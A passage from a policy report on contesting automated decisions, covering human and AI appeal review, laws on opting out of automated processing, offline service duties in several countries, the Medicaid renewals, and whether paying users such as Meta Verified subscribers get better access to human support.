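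An appeal usually gives the reviewer information the software did not have, because the person concerned can explain what it got wrong. For example, an analyst who sees the customer's payslip has a fact that the fraud filter lacked. This is a good reason to expect review to correct more mistakes in appeals than in experiments where a person checks an AI system's answers using the same facts. A review that reopens the file without hearing from the customer gives up the main advantage of an appeal.

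### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green finds that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement then makes a faulty system look legitimate, because an agency can point to the person checking it and blame them when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public review and approval before adopting it.

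Uber's defence of its account closures fits this description because the company relied on staff but could not show that their role was more than symbolic. Michigan's fraud findings also fit it, because many were wrong even when an employee had been involved.

One reply to Green is that oversight has worked in some settings, including the child protection experiment. That weakens Green's claim about what people can do, but it supports the demand for evidence that oversight works. If social workers improve on an algorithm while hurried court staff miss obvious defects, an agency should have to test its own reviewers before relying on them.

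A second reply is that Green's criticism applies better to staff who check a system's output all day than to people who hear appeals. A reviewer on appeal deals with a specific objection and often has new evidence. But appeals can make a bad system look legitimate. A company that wrongly refuses thousands of people can advertise its fair and generous appeals process, knowing that only a tenth of them will use it.

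Green's proposal to require approval before a system goes live would also not replace individual review. Even a carefully tested fraud filter would freeze some innocent customers' accounts, and those customers would need someone to lift the freeze within the week. Records of successful appeals can also show when a system needs new approval.

### Average and dependable accuracy

Human reviewers are not a reliable standard for measuring AI. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence from exams, where several people can mark the same answer. In the UK's clinical exams for physicians, the examiner's strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail results. In another study, 28 people graded computing students' work using the same marking guide and showed almost no agreement. They were also inconsistent when they graded the same work twice.

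AI models can have high average scores and still fail repeatedly on particular questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 tries right, four per variant, in only 86% of the groups.

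The drop from about 97% to 86% is the difference between average and dependable performance, but it does not show that people are more dependable. Human raters answered 90.8% of the 136 original questions correctly, and all four raters were right on only 86 of them. The researchers had also removed questions that fewer than three of the four raters solved, which raises the human score. Someone who is right 90.8% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time.

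If the models' mistakes were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right about 61% of the time. The best models do better because their mistakes are concentrated on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Models from different companies often failed the same question, and in one group 15 of the 18 failed the same variant. Someone who appeals from one AI system to another could therefore get the same wrong answer again.

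People and models also found different subjects hard. Models were relatively bad at reading text in images, which people found easy, while people struggled with logical deduction. In about 8% of their wrong answers, models accepted a false premise or solved a familiar puzzle without noticing that the question had changed an important detail. A similar mistake could keep the example account frozen if no one notices that the payment that looks like fraud is a first wage from a new job.

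These are short questions, many of them about pictures, so we can't infer from the results how accurately an AI model would review an appeal. They are still a reason to choose a reviewer whose mistakes differ from the original system's. At present, this is a better practical argument for a human reviewer than the claim that people are more accurate, but it would weaken if companies could build AI reviewers whose mistakes were different enough.

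### Whether there is a right to a human decision

Even if AI reviewers were better in every measurable way, people might still have a right to a human. Aziz Huq, a law professor, argues against a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq considers four possible grounds for it:

- accuracy across the population, which machines can often match or improve on
- the interest in taking part and receiving reasons, which human decisions often do not satisfy either
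- the interest in a reasoned decision about oneself as an individual, although people also judge by categories and rules of thumb
- harm to others or to society, which would justify limits on particular systems.

Huq concludes that none of these supports a general right, and that people should instead usually have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination. Calibration normally means that a system's probabilities match what happens. For instance, if a system gives a group of borrowers a 20% risk of default, about a fifth of them should default. Under such a right, the customer with the frozen account could demand a better filter but would not necessarily be entitled to talk to a person.

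In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend a right to challenge AI decisions. They argue that, besides improving accuracy, a challenge respects the person's dignity by giving them a part in the process, and makes the decision-maker answer an objection. The US Supreme Court gave a related reason in *Goldberg v. Kelly* when it required that welfare recipients be allowed to speak to whoever decided their case. But being heard may not always require a human. A clerk who reads a standard reply aloud provides almost none of what Kaminski and Urban want, and an AI reviewer could provide much of it if it understood the objection, asked about it and changed its decision.

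The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and the philosopher Mark Alfano, whose joint work Ji discusses, add that recourse should be robust, meaning that a person should be able to reverse unfavourable decisions in many different circumstances. One successful appeal does not show this. On this view, a high average success rate is not enough if the same people lose every time because the reviewer keeps missing the same fact.

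Reuben Binns argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) that human judgment serves individual justice, which means assessing a case on its own merits without generalising from others. A model that learns from past cases has to generalise. An applicant who has just finished an apprenticeship as an electrician may differ from all earlier applicants in a way that matters to the decision, and a person can decide that the usual pattern does not apply.

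The objection to Binns is that people generalise too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a study of UK bail decisions in which simple decision trees with only a few factors accurately predicted what judges did. This suggests that many judges do not consider cases individually in routine work, though it does not show that they are unable to. The paper also gives reasons to want human judgment anyway, such as morally relevant information the algorithm lacked or a belief that human decisions are more legitimate. A right to individual justice would therefore have to guarantee the reviewer's time and attention as well as their presence.

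The philosopher John Tasioulas emphasises answerability. He argues that people care whether their judge can take responsibility for the judgment and is a fellow human who could be judged too. An AI system can produce reasons, but nobody can meaningfully blame it for bad ones. This argument does not depend on accuracy, so it would still hold if AI improved.

But organisations can answer for what their software does. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt for its chatbot's wrong answer without needing to find a person who had written it. For a €60 purchase or a removed comment, a company that must give reasons and pay for its mistakes may be answerable enough. Tasioulas's argument is more convincing when a decision condemns someone, as a finding of fraud does, or takes away what they live on. It is then reasonable to want a person to look at the evidence and put their name to the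 decision, even if a machine would be right slightly more often.

### Combining AI and human review

A bank can use both AI and human reviewers by letting customers go to a human if an AI reviewer refuses to lift a freeze. Suppose 1,000 people contest a freeze, of whom 600 are innocent and 400 are thieves using someone else's account. Suppose also that an AI reviewer is right 97% of the time, a human is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

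| Who reviews | Innocent customers still frozen | Accounts released to thieves | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| AI only | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| AI, then a human for everyone it refuses | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| AI, then a human for those with new evidence | 4 | 16 | 20 |

If the bank uses human review from the start, it leaves 42 more innocent customers without their money than AI review would. Sending every AI refusal to a human unfreezes the accounts of 16 of the 18 innocent customers still locked out after AI review, but the human also wrongly releases 39 accounts that the AI had kept frozen. Someone who believes in an absolute right to a human decision has to accept those wrongful releases, which may cause other people to lose their savings.

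The last row assumes that a human sees only customers who send something new, such as a payslip, and that 16 of the 18 innocent customers and 40 of the 388 thieves can do this. The human lifts the freezes of 14 innocent customers and, by mistake, four thieves. This gives the fewest mistakes overall, because the second review adds new information as well as a second opinion. But the two innocent customers without a document never reach a person, so the bank should accept other evidence, such as a phone call to the employer.

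These figures depend on the human reviewer making up their own mind. Chanda and colleagues' physicians resisted wrong answers that seemed to have support only about 35% of the time. If every refusal went to a reviewer who resisted well-argued AI refusals at that rate, 12 of the 18 innocent customers would stay frozen instead of two. This is another reason to show the reviewer the customer's evidence before the AI's answer.

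## Leaving the automated route without qualifying again

Even when a bank combines AI and human review well, it decides which customers reach a human. To pass the exit test, it has to let customers choose a human themselves without losing their claim. Several laws give people a right to leave an automated route, but far fewer protect what they have already proved or their place in the queue.

### When people leave

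People can leave at three moments, with different things at stake:

1. Beforehand, a person refuses to let software decide. A job applicant might read that a program will score all applications and ask for a person instead. The applicant has proved nothing yet and so has little to repeat, but has to learn about the program in time.
2. Midway, a person gives up on a process they have started. An applicant for a residence permit might upload a passport and a lease, find that the website keeps rejecting the photograph, and take the case to a counter. The applicant could lose the documents already accepted and a place in the queue.
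3. Afterwards, a person rejects a result. A borrower whom a scoring model has refused might want a decision that does not depend on the score. The refusal may stay in the file and sway whoever decides next.

Rejecting a result overlaps with escalation, but a reviewer on appeal checks the automated decision, whereas after exit someone decides the case on its evidence, as if the software had never scored it. If a loan officer sees a score of 560 against a cut-off of 620 and confirms the refusal, the lender has offered a limited form of appeal but no exit.

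### Cancelling and deleting

Leaving the automated route differs from cancelling a contract because the person still wants the service. If a customer only wants to stop dealing with a phone company's chatbot and the company closes the account, it has cancelled a contract that the customer meant to keep. Spain's Law 10/2025, as published in the BOE, groups cancellation requests with fault reports and tariff changes, and defines complaints separately.

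Deleting data is different from leaving the automated route, and it would usually be a mistake for someone leaving midway. The GDPR lets people have their data erased in some circumstances, but that data may include the identity check and payslips needed by the staff member who takes over the case. A good exit stops the software from using the data but keeps the whole file available to staff.

### California's opt-out

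California has the most detailed right to leave the automated route. Businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply with new rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) from 1 January 2027, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The payments news site PYMNTS quotes a definition of significant decisions as those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare.

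The text of the regulations, from the CPPA (2026), covers leaving beforehand and midway:

1. Before using the technology, the business must explain what it will decide, how to opt out, and how the business will decide about people who do.
2. The business must offer at least two ways to opt out, one of which reflects how it mainly deals with its customers. A cookie banner does not count.
3. If a person opts out before processing starts, the business may not start it. If the person opts out later, the business must stop as soon as it feasibly can, and within 15 business days. It must also tell its contractors to stop.
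4. The business must let the person confirm that it has acted on the request, and must generally wait 12 months before asking them to opt back in.

The duty to describe the alternative process is useful because a business must have one before it can describe it. But the regulations set no deadline for completing that process. A large landlord could promise to read applications by hand and take six weeks, by which time the flats would be gone. The 15 business days are also long for someone who leaves midway, since software can finish a decision in seconds. The opt-out rules do not require a business to undo a decision the software has already made.

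A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, know how to interpret the software's output, and consider whatever the person sends. Many companies will probably choose this exception, because only people who dislike the result will appeal. Their customers then have to go through an automated decision before they can reach a person.

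The exception also brings back an identity check. To appeal, a person must pass the verification that the regulations require for other privacy requests, such as a request to see one's data. Opting out requires no account or formal verification, although the business may ask for what it needs to find the right file. Appeals have the stricter rule because a stranger who appealed could change a decision about someone else, whereas opting that person out would do limited damage. As with other privacy requests, the business has 45 days to respond to an appeal, or up to 90 if it explains the delay.

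Two further exceptions require neither an opt-out nor an appeal. Employers and schools may use software to assess applicants' ability to perform, and employers may use it to allocate work and pay, as long as the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The job applicant who asked for a person beforehand would have no right to one in California if the employer's software met those conditions.

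### South Korea and China

Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse a decision made by a fully automated system if it significantly affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then set the decision aside or have a human process the case again, unless it has a justifiable reason not to. This helps people who leave the automated route after the result, while California's opt-out does little for them.

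The exceptions remove much of this right to refuse. A person cannot refuse a decision if they consented to it, if it was made under a law, or if their contract with the organisation required it. A bank would rely on the account contract and a lender on the consent form, and the customer would have only a right to an explanation. The article also does not cover automatic decisions by administrative authorities, which come under separate legislation.

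As written, China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives a broader right. Under Article 24, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Unlike South Korea's law, the article lists no exceptions. For personalised marketing, a company must offer either a version that ignores personal characteristics or a convenient way to refuse.

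However, Article 24 does not specify what a company must do after someone refuses an automated decision. A Chinese lender could accept an applicant's refusal and then make no decision at all, leaving the applicant without a loan. South Korea's narrower right is more useful to the people it covers, because it normally obliges the organisation to act in response.

### Duties to keep an offline route

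A right to refuse software is of little use if the agency has closed its counters. Some of the strongest protection for people leaving the automated route therefore comes from rules unrelated to AI, on how public bodies must stay reachable.

France began requiring online applications for some residence permits in 2021, starting with students on 1 May. La Cimade, an association that supports migrants, and several other groups challenged the rules before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. In *Nos 452798, 452806, 454716* (2022), the court accepted that the state may make an online service compulsory. It rejected the argument that equality, the continuity of public services or the rights of disabled people rule this out in principle.

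But the state must preserve normal access to the service and let people exercise their rights in practice. How much this requires depends on the service's purpose, the complexity of the procedure, the consequences for applicants, and how well they can use the website. A residence application can determine whether someone may stay and work in France, so the judges set two conditions. The state must help people who lack access to digital tools or struggle with the procedure, in person if remote help is not enough. It must also offer another way to apply to anyone who, even with help, cannot use the website because of how it is designed or works.

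The government had met neither condition. Its decree provided no alternative, and the ministry did not define the help until August 2021. That help was due to be fully in place in November, six months after students had to start using the website. The judges annulled the rules insofar as they failed to meet these conditions. Until the government wrote new ones, officials had to accept an application by other means from anyone the website had blocked. The new decree appeared in the Journal officiel (2023), France's official gazette, the following March.

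People kept having trouble with the website, and ten associations went back to court. On 5 May 2026 the Conseil d'État ordered the state to take the measures needed to make the service work, according to the Fédération des acteurs de la solidarité's *Recours sur l’Administration Numérique des Étrangers en France* (2026). Where an online service is compulsory, the authorities must ensure that users can carry out their procedures, according to the Conseil d'État's *Public services*. France terre d'asile's *Veille sociale et juridique Juillet 2026* (2026) reports that in July the court added that the alternative route is not limited to the first filing. Users therefore also have a right to leave the online route midway, for instance when the website accepts an application but then will not take a missing document.

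In France, applicants still have to qualify to leave the online route and apply at a counter. They must first do everything that is up to them online, including asking for the official help, and still find it impossible to apply. Preferring a counter is not enough. The requirement spares the state from running two complete systems, but the people who most need a counter may also be the least able to document a technical fault.

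Brussels offers a freer choice because its joint decree and ordinance of early 2024 lets public bodies provide services digitally but requires them to keep a physical counter, a telephone service and exchanges by post. Several associations and two trade union federations challenged parts of it. Belgium's Constitutional Court rejected their case on the condition that public bodies keep this triple guarantee or an equivalent one (Cour constitutionnelle, *La Cour rejette le recours dirigé contre la législation bruxelloise*, 2025). The literacy association Lire et Écrire (2025), one of the claimants, still welcomed the ruling as confirmation that public bodies must provide at least all three.

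The court's phrase about an equivalent guarantee is broader than that. A public body might argue that a video booth in a library replaces its counter. A judge would then have to decide whether the booth works for someone who cannot read, the kind of person the association had in mind.

Catalonia has dealt with a different obstacle, offices that turn away anyone without an appointment. *Ley 9/2025, de 13 de noviembre* (2025), published in the BOE, bans compulsory appointments and allows public bodies to use appointments only to improve in-person service. It also lets people choose whether to get help at an office, by phone or online, but only through channels "available at each moment", so an agency that closes an office does not obviously break the law. The Catalan government must publish a yearly report on in-person service, average waits, the use of appointments and complaints, broken down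 by territory, which should at least reveal closures.

### The four costs of requalification

A second route helps less if people have to start again on it. Requalification can cost them in four ways:

1. They prove their identity again, for example by bringing a passport to a branch after the app has already checked it.
2. They prove their eligibility again, with the same payslips, lease or medical letter.
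3. They lose a place in the queue, a price, a status or a benefit.
4. They are scored afresh, and the new assessment may come out worse. A US borrower who abandons an online application and applies again at a branch may get a second credit check on file, which typically lowers a credit score by a few points.

California's opt-out limits the first burden, and Catalonia's law limits the second. Catalan public bodies may not ask for data or documents that a public administration already holds or can obtain, so an applicant who moves from the website to an office can refuse to submit the same certificate again. The law also lets people correct a first mistake made in good faith without being fined or losing a benefit. An authority that suspects fraud must establish it in a reasoned decision. A rule like this could have helped many of the parents in the Dutch childcare affair. The Catalan rule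 has exceptions, including for penalties that follow from EU law.

Four other rules address the third cost. The GDPR's preamble treats consent as freely given only if a person can refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". A bank that relies on consent to automate a decision therefore cannot charge customers a fee for refusing or give them a worse account. The standard does not apply if the bank relies on the contract or on a law instead, and a bank that knows the rules will usually choose the contract.

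California bans retaliation against people who use their privacy rights, including the right to opt out. A business may not refuse them service, charge them more or give them lower quality because they opted out. But it may vary price or quality if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the person's data to the business. It is unclear whether a slow manual process counts as lower quality or as a normal result of doing the work by hand.

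Under Article 4(4) of Spain's Law 10/2025, a company that provides a continuing service, such as electricity, may not suspend the service over a matter the customer has already complained about until the company has given a reasoned reply. The ban continues if the customer takes the dispute to an out-of-court body. If an automated meter reading produces a €900 bill for a small flat and the customer disputes it, the supplier cannot cut off the power for non-payment of that bill while the complaint is open. Exceptions apply for safety and where a sector's own rules provide otherwise.

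The Spanish rule stops a company from suspending a service after the customer complains, but does not require it to restore a service that software has already cut off. Even without the separate rules for banks, it would not help the customer with the frozen account, who could not have complained about the freeze before it happened.

Medicaid, which insures Americans with low incomes, gives the strongest protection. A state must normally give at least ten days' notice before it ends someone's coverage. If the person asks for a hearing before the date in the notice, coverage generally continues until the hearing decision. The rule follows the logic of *Goldberg v. Kelly*. If the person loses, the state may try to recover the cost of care provided while the case was pending, so some people with a good case will drop their coverage rather than take the risk.

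| Cost | Strongest protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Proving identity again | California: no formal verification to opt out | Verification returns for an appeal |
| Proving eligibility again | Catalonia: no resupplying documents that public bodies hold | Does not cover companies |
| Losing a place, price, status or benefit | Medicaid: coverage continues during an appeal | Person may have to repay, and must act within days |
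| Being scored afresh | California: no further use of the same software | A person may still reassess everything |

None of these rules clearly protects a person's place in a queue. Ji argues that when an AI-mediated route fails, someone should acknowledge and repair the alternatives it closed off. For an applicant who has spent two weeks trying to use a faulty website, the simplest repair is to treat the paper application as filed on the date of the first online attempt.

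### What repeated proof costs: the Medicaid renewals

Over about a year and a half, the United States made tens of millions of people prove again that they were eligible for Medicaid. In March 2020 Congress had given states extra Medicaid money on condition that they kept almost everyone enrolled during the pandemic. The condition ended on 31 March 2023, and the states began to recheck everyone.

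By September 2024, states had dropped more than 25 million people, or 31% of those whose renewals they had completed, according to KFF. About 17 million of those dropped (69%) lost coverage for procedural reasons, because they had not returned a form or had left out a document, or because the letter had gone to an old address. The states never established whether these people still qualified.

Some of them no longer qualified and had no reason to answer, for example because they had a new job with health insurance. In 2022 the federal health department projected that 15 million people would lose coverage and that 6.8 million of them would still be eligible. The paperwork figure is therefore an upper limit on this kind of mistake among people dropped for procedural reasons, and probably well above the true number.

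In early 2024, KFF surveyed 1,227 adults who had been on Medicaid before the renewals began. About a fifth, a little over 200 people, had lost their coverage at some point, so the percentages for this group are approximate. Of these, 47% were back on Medicaid when surveyed, 23% had no insurance, and seven in ten had been uninsured for at least a while. A few of those who returned may have qualified again only because their income had fallen, but many were eligible people whose coverage the state had ended and then restored.

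Software caused some of these losses but prevented many more. States can renew people automatically, without a form, by checking wage records and other data they already hold, and about six in ten successful renewals worked this way. But in about 30 states the system checked each household as a unit. Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so a child could lose coverage because the system could not confirm a parent's eligibility. After federal officials discovered the fault in 2023, nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, got their coverage back.

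A person who returned the form late also had some protection. For most enrollees, a state must accept a renewal form up to 90 days after ending their coverage, without requiring a new application. This removes part of the second cost, though anyone who falls ill in the meantime may have to pay for care first and hope that the state backdates the coverage.

These people had not chosen to leave an automated route, so their renewals are evidence only about the effect of making people prove their eligibility again. The renewals suggest that an organisation which does this will lose many people entitled to stay. A 2025 federal law requires states to recheck adults in Medicaid's expansion group, mostly people of working age, every six months instead of every year, for renewals due from 31 December 2026.

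### A test with matched applicants

An auditor can measure how much applicants must requalify when they leave the automated route by sending two matched applicants through the same process. For example, both apply for housing benefit on the same day, with the same income, rent and documents. One finishes online, while the other proves their identity, uploads four of the five documents, and takes the case to a counter on day 12 because the website will not accept the lease.

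| | Stays online | Leaves on day 12 | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Documents handed over | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Days from first attempt to decision | 21 | 38 | 17 |

The raw differences overstate the penalty for leaving the automated route, because counter staff take longer than software with every applicant. Adding a third matched applicant, who starts at the counter, separates that delay from the penalty. If that applicant gets a decision in 26 days, then five of the 17 extra days come from manual work. The other 12 come from the office restarting the second applicant's wait when they came to the counter.

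The auditor should sort the steps and documents in the same way. Going to the counter is an unavoidable extra step. If the other four steps are a second identity check and three forms with the same answers as before, they count as requalification. So does having to resubmit the four documents that the website had already accepted. Submitting the lease does not count as requalification, because the office never had it.

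The lost days may also cost the applicant money. If the office pays the benefit from the date of the claim and treats the counter visit as a new claim, an applicant who left a website that did not work loses 12 days of benefit, or €240 at €20 a day.

As with other test contacts, the auditor needs many sets of applicants and should choose at random which applicant in each set leaves. In real data, the people who leave tend to have harder cases, so if the auditor compared them with those who stay, delays caused by their cases would look like delays caused by leaving. An office passes if it doesn't ask again for anything it has already accepted, keeps the original date, and takes no longer than it does for people who started at the counter. The auditor should also check that all three applicants get the same decision.

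### Fraud, gaming and duplicate systems

Fraud is the most serious objection to letting people leave the automated route easily. A thief who cannot get past an app's face scan might try a branch where staff only glance at a passport. If the organisation has to accept whatever the person proved earlier, the thief needs to beat only the weaker of the two checks. California's regulations partly address this by letting a business deny an opt-out request if it has a reasonable, good-faith and documented belief that the request is fraudulent. The business must explain that belief to the requester.

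The objection justifies equally strong checks on both routes, but not treating the slower route as suspicious. In 2025 the US Social Security Administration added a fraud check to benefit claims made by phone. Nextgov reported that, according to an internal document, two of more than 110,000 claims had a high probability of fraud. It also reported that the check had slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%. The agency delayed a very large number of honest people to find two suspicious claims, though the check may also have deterred some thieves whom these figures do not show.

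People might also leave the automated route just to get another try. Suppose human staff wrongly approve 10% of applicants who do not qualify, and their mistakes are independent. An unqualified applicant who can get three human decisions has a 27% chance of being approved at least once. An organisation can prevent this by allowing one human decision per application unless the person has new evidence. It can also give staff the facts from earlier attempts without the score. A loan officer would then see that the applicant declared €1,800 a month online and €2,700 at the branch, and could ask why.

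Running duplicate systems costs money, which is hardest on small organisations. Suppose an agency handles 100,000 applications a year, each costing €3 online and €30 at a counter, and 5% of applicants leave the online route. The extra handling costs €135,000, on top of the rent for the counters. This is a fair argument for the French approach, which reserves the alternative for people who cannot use the website, but a poor one for requalification, which adds the cost of rechecking information the agency already has. If staff spend five minutes rechecking each of four documents for those 5,000 people, they use about 1,670 hours, or €50,000 at €30 an hour.

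The cost of letting people leave also depends on how well the automated route works, since fewer people leave a good one. An agency that finds exit too expensive might first try improving the automated route.

Sometimes a fresh check is justified:

- The facts may have changed. A payslip from eight months ago says little about someone's income today.
- The new request needs stronger proof than the earlier one, as when a customer who only viewed a balance now wants to change where the wages go.
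- There are specific signs of impersonation, apart from the wish to leave.
- A law sets a renewal date that applies to everyone.

In all these cases the organisation would have asked the same of a person who stayed on the automated route, and that is the simplest way to tell a fair check from requalification. The check should also cover only what is in doubt. An office that needs a newer payslip can ask for it without revisiting the passport, the lease or the date of the claim.

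## Equal access for free and paying users

Companies that let people leave the automated route have to pay staff to help them, and some cover the cost by selling access to those staff. Whether this is fair to free users depends on what equal access is supposed to guarantee.

### A common minimum or identical treatment

Equal access can mean that every user is entitled to the same minimum, and a company may sell anything above it, such as a faster answer. It can also mean identical treatment, so that free users join the same queue and reach the same staff as paying users.

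Suppose the bank in the frozen account example lifts a premium customer's freeze in ten minutes and a free customer's in two days. Both have rent due in four days, so both can pay on time. The bank meets a standard that requires a reasonable minimum for everyone, but not one that requires identical treatment. If the free customer has to wait nine days, the bank meets neither standard.

Read strictly, the equal access test requires identical treatment for free and paying users, because it counts time as well as outcome. This seems right for the decision itself, since the same payslip should lead to the same result on any plan, but too strict for delays that do the customer no real harm.

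Selling faster service can lengthen free users' wait, or shorten it if the fees pay for more staff. Suppose 30 customers, ten of them premium, are waiting for one analyst who takes six minutes per case. If the analyst takes them in random order, they wait 93 minutes on average for an answer. If premium customers go first, their average wait falls to 33 minutes and the free customers' rises to 123. But if the premium fees pay for a second analyst, the free customers' average falls to 63 minutes, even though they still go last.

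A company that sells fast support has a reason to keep free support slow, because few people would pay to skip a short queue. Free support therefore needs a fixed minimum standard, such as a decision within two days, that does not depend on how many customers upgrade.

### What belongs in the minimum

A safeguard plausibly belongs in the minimum for all users if only the company can provide it and people suffer serious harm without it. Correcting an error that has serious effects meets both conditions, because nobody else can change the company's records. So does restoring a wrongly closed account. If the company charged for either, it would earn money from its own mistakes.

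Reporting fraud also belongs there, because a report protects other users too. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had not given users adequate tools to report scam advertisements. Meta can still contest this.

Hacked accounts are a harder case because the company may have done nothing wrong, and working out who owns an account takes effort. But the company should at least lock out the thief for free, since only it can do so and the thief may be using the account to defraud the owner's friends. A company can reasonably charge for advice on attracting followers, or for late-night help with ordinary questions.

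### Meta Verified

Meta Verified, a subscription that Meta launched in 2023, is the clearest case of a company selling access to staff. Subscribers got a badge and, in the company's words, "access to a real person" for common account issues (Fortune, 2023). Social Media Today reported that Mark Bowness, an early subscriber in Australia, had tried for years to get a Facebook advertising account restored and succeeded within days of signing up, paying about $12 a month.

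According to Meta's help page, subscribers get support by email and chat. The page directs other users to Meta's help centres and, where available, the Meta AI chatbot. Advertisers have their own support page, and people in the EU can use a form that routes them to a contact channel. Meta has no general public phone number for customer service.

Many free users report that they cannot reach a person after a ban. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) describes Jasmine Ault of Toronto, who lost a Facebook account with 20 years of memories and could find only chatbots to talk to. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people often have to appeal a mistaken ban to more AI. More than 500 people complained to the BBC in 2025 about bans they could not appeal or discuss with anyone at Meta, according to a report republished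 by MyJoyOnline. Meta often reversed bans when the BBC raised individual cases.

Paying does not reliably solve the problem. 6abc's *Paying Meta for 'Verified' Facebook customer service still can't restore stolen account* describes a subscriber who could not tell whether he was chatting with a bot or a person. The agent sent him back to the automated help page and closed the case.

People whose accounts Meta has closed face a further obstacle, because they need an account to subscribe to Meta Verified. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, received more than 750 public comments for *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), mostly from users who disputed or did not understand their own bans. Some had opened a new account just to buy Meta Verified and still got no meaningful help. Others lost the new account too, because Meta forbids banned users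 to open another.

Personal connections can matter more than payment. In the Board's case, an Instagram user had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed these threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board agreed with the user's ban, but noted that a target without such contacts would have had no recourse.

These reports show that Meta offers paying users a channel that free users lack. It is unclear how much the channel affects the outcome, because people who got their accounts back easily had little reason to write to the BBC or the Board. Measuring the effect would require Meta to publish how many wrongly banned users on each plan get their accounts back, and how quickly.

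### Meta's account and the regulators' findings

Meta acknowledged in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that its support "hasn't always met expectations". It announced a central support page and simpler appeals, and reported that better AI was helping it avoid disabling accounts by mistake. In March 2026 it extended an AI support assistant to users wherever Meta AI was available. The assistant responds in under five seconds and can reset passwords, report scams and show people appeal options.

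This raises the minimum level of support for free users with simple problems, but Meta did not list restoring a disabled account among the assistant's tasks. Meta also reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30% in relative terms. It did not give the underlying figures, and a 30% relative rise could mean an increase from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%.

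In October 2025 the European Commission took the preliminary view that the appeals process on Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence, according to PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*. Without these, a reviewer has only the facts that led to the ban.

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make its reporting tools and complaint system easily accessible in the EU (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The commitments are legally binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of the previous 11 to 20.

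### Article 20 of the Digital Services Act

The Commission's demands rest partly on Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which sets a common minimum for online platforms whether or not their users pay. Most small companies are exempt. The article works as follows:

1. A user can complain if a platform removes a post, suspends an account or cuts off earnings because of illegal content or a breach of its rules. A person who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.
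2. Complaining is free, and users have at least six months to do it.
3. The platform must handle complaints promptly, carefully and without discrimination, and reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds.
4. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.
5. The platform must give the user its reasons and explain how to take the dispute to an independent body.

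Article 20 does not entitle the user to talk to anyone, and it sets no fixed deadline for a reply. Its ban on purely automated decisions applies to each complaint, so a platform would be stretching the wording if it argued that staff supervise automated decisions by checking a sample of them.

Many people who submitted comments to the Oversight Board complained that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. A human could hardly have read the appeals that quickly, but the comments came from around the world, so they do not establish a breach of EU law. The Board recommends letting users give written reasons and prioritising human review in borderline cases. It considers an appeal ineffective if the same automated process reviews the same information again.

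Free users in the EU can also go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe at no cost, but platforms rarely send it the content it needs to review a ban. The Centre does not accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts. Many of the Board's commenters reported that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content, and people facing this serious accusation cannot use this route.

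### Free services in California and Spain

The new customer service laws in California and Spain protect free users much less than Article 20 does. California's AB 1609, which gives customers a way to ask for a human agent, defines services as those a customer has paid for or will pay for. The final text, as reproduced by CalMatters, also excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option" to people who could pay later.

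Read literally, this also excludes the paying customers of any service that has a free plan. A Meta Verified subscriber in California would have no right to an agent under the law, because Facebook is free. A company could avoid the law by adding a very basic free plan. A court might instead rely on the words "parts of services" and exclude only the free part. That reading makes more sense, particularly since another of the law's definitions mentions social networks, most of which are free to join.

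The exclusion may extend beyond the right to an agent to the ban on passing off a chatbot as a human. The law defines a customer service chatbot by its use in selling or delivering "goods or services", so the provider of a free service could argue that the ban does not apply.

Spain's Law 10/2025, as published in the BOE, contains clauses that are hard to reconcile:

- Article 2(1) includes services that are "temporalmente gratuita" (temporarily free) because of a promotion. It appears in the paragraph on basic services such as electricity and phones.
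- Article 2(8) applies the law to "la oferta onerosa", meaning products and services supplied for payment.
- Article 3(1) counts people with a contract as customers "independientemente de su carácter oneroso o gratuito", whether it is paid or free.

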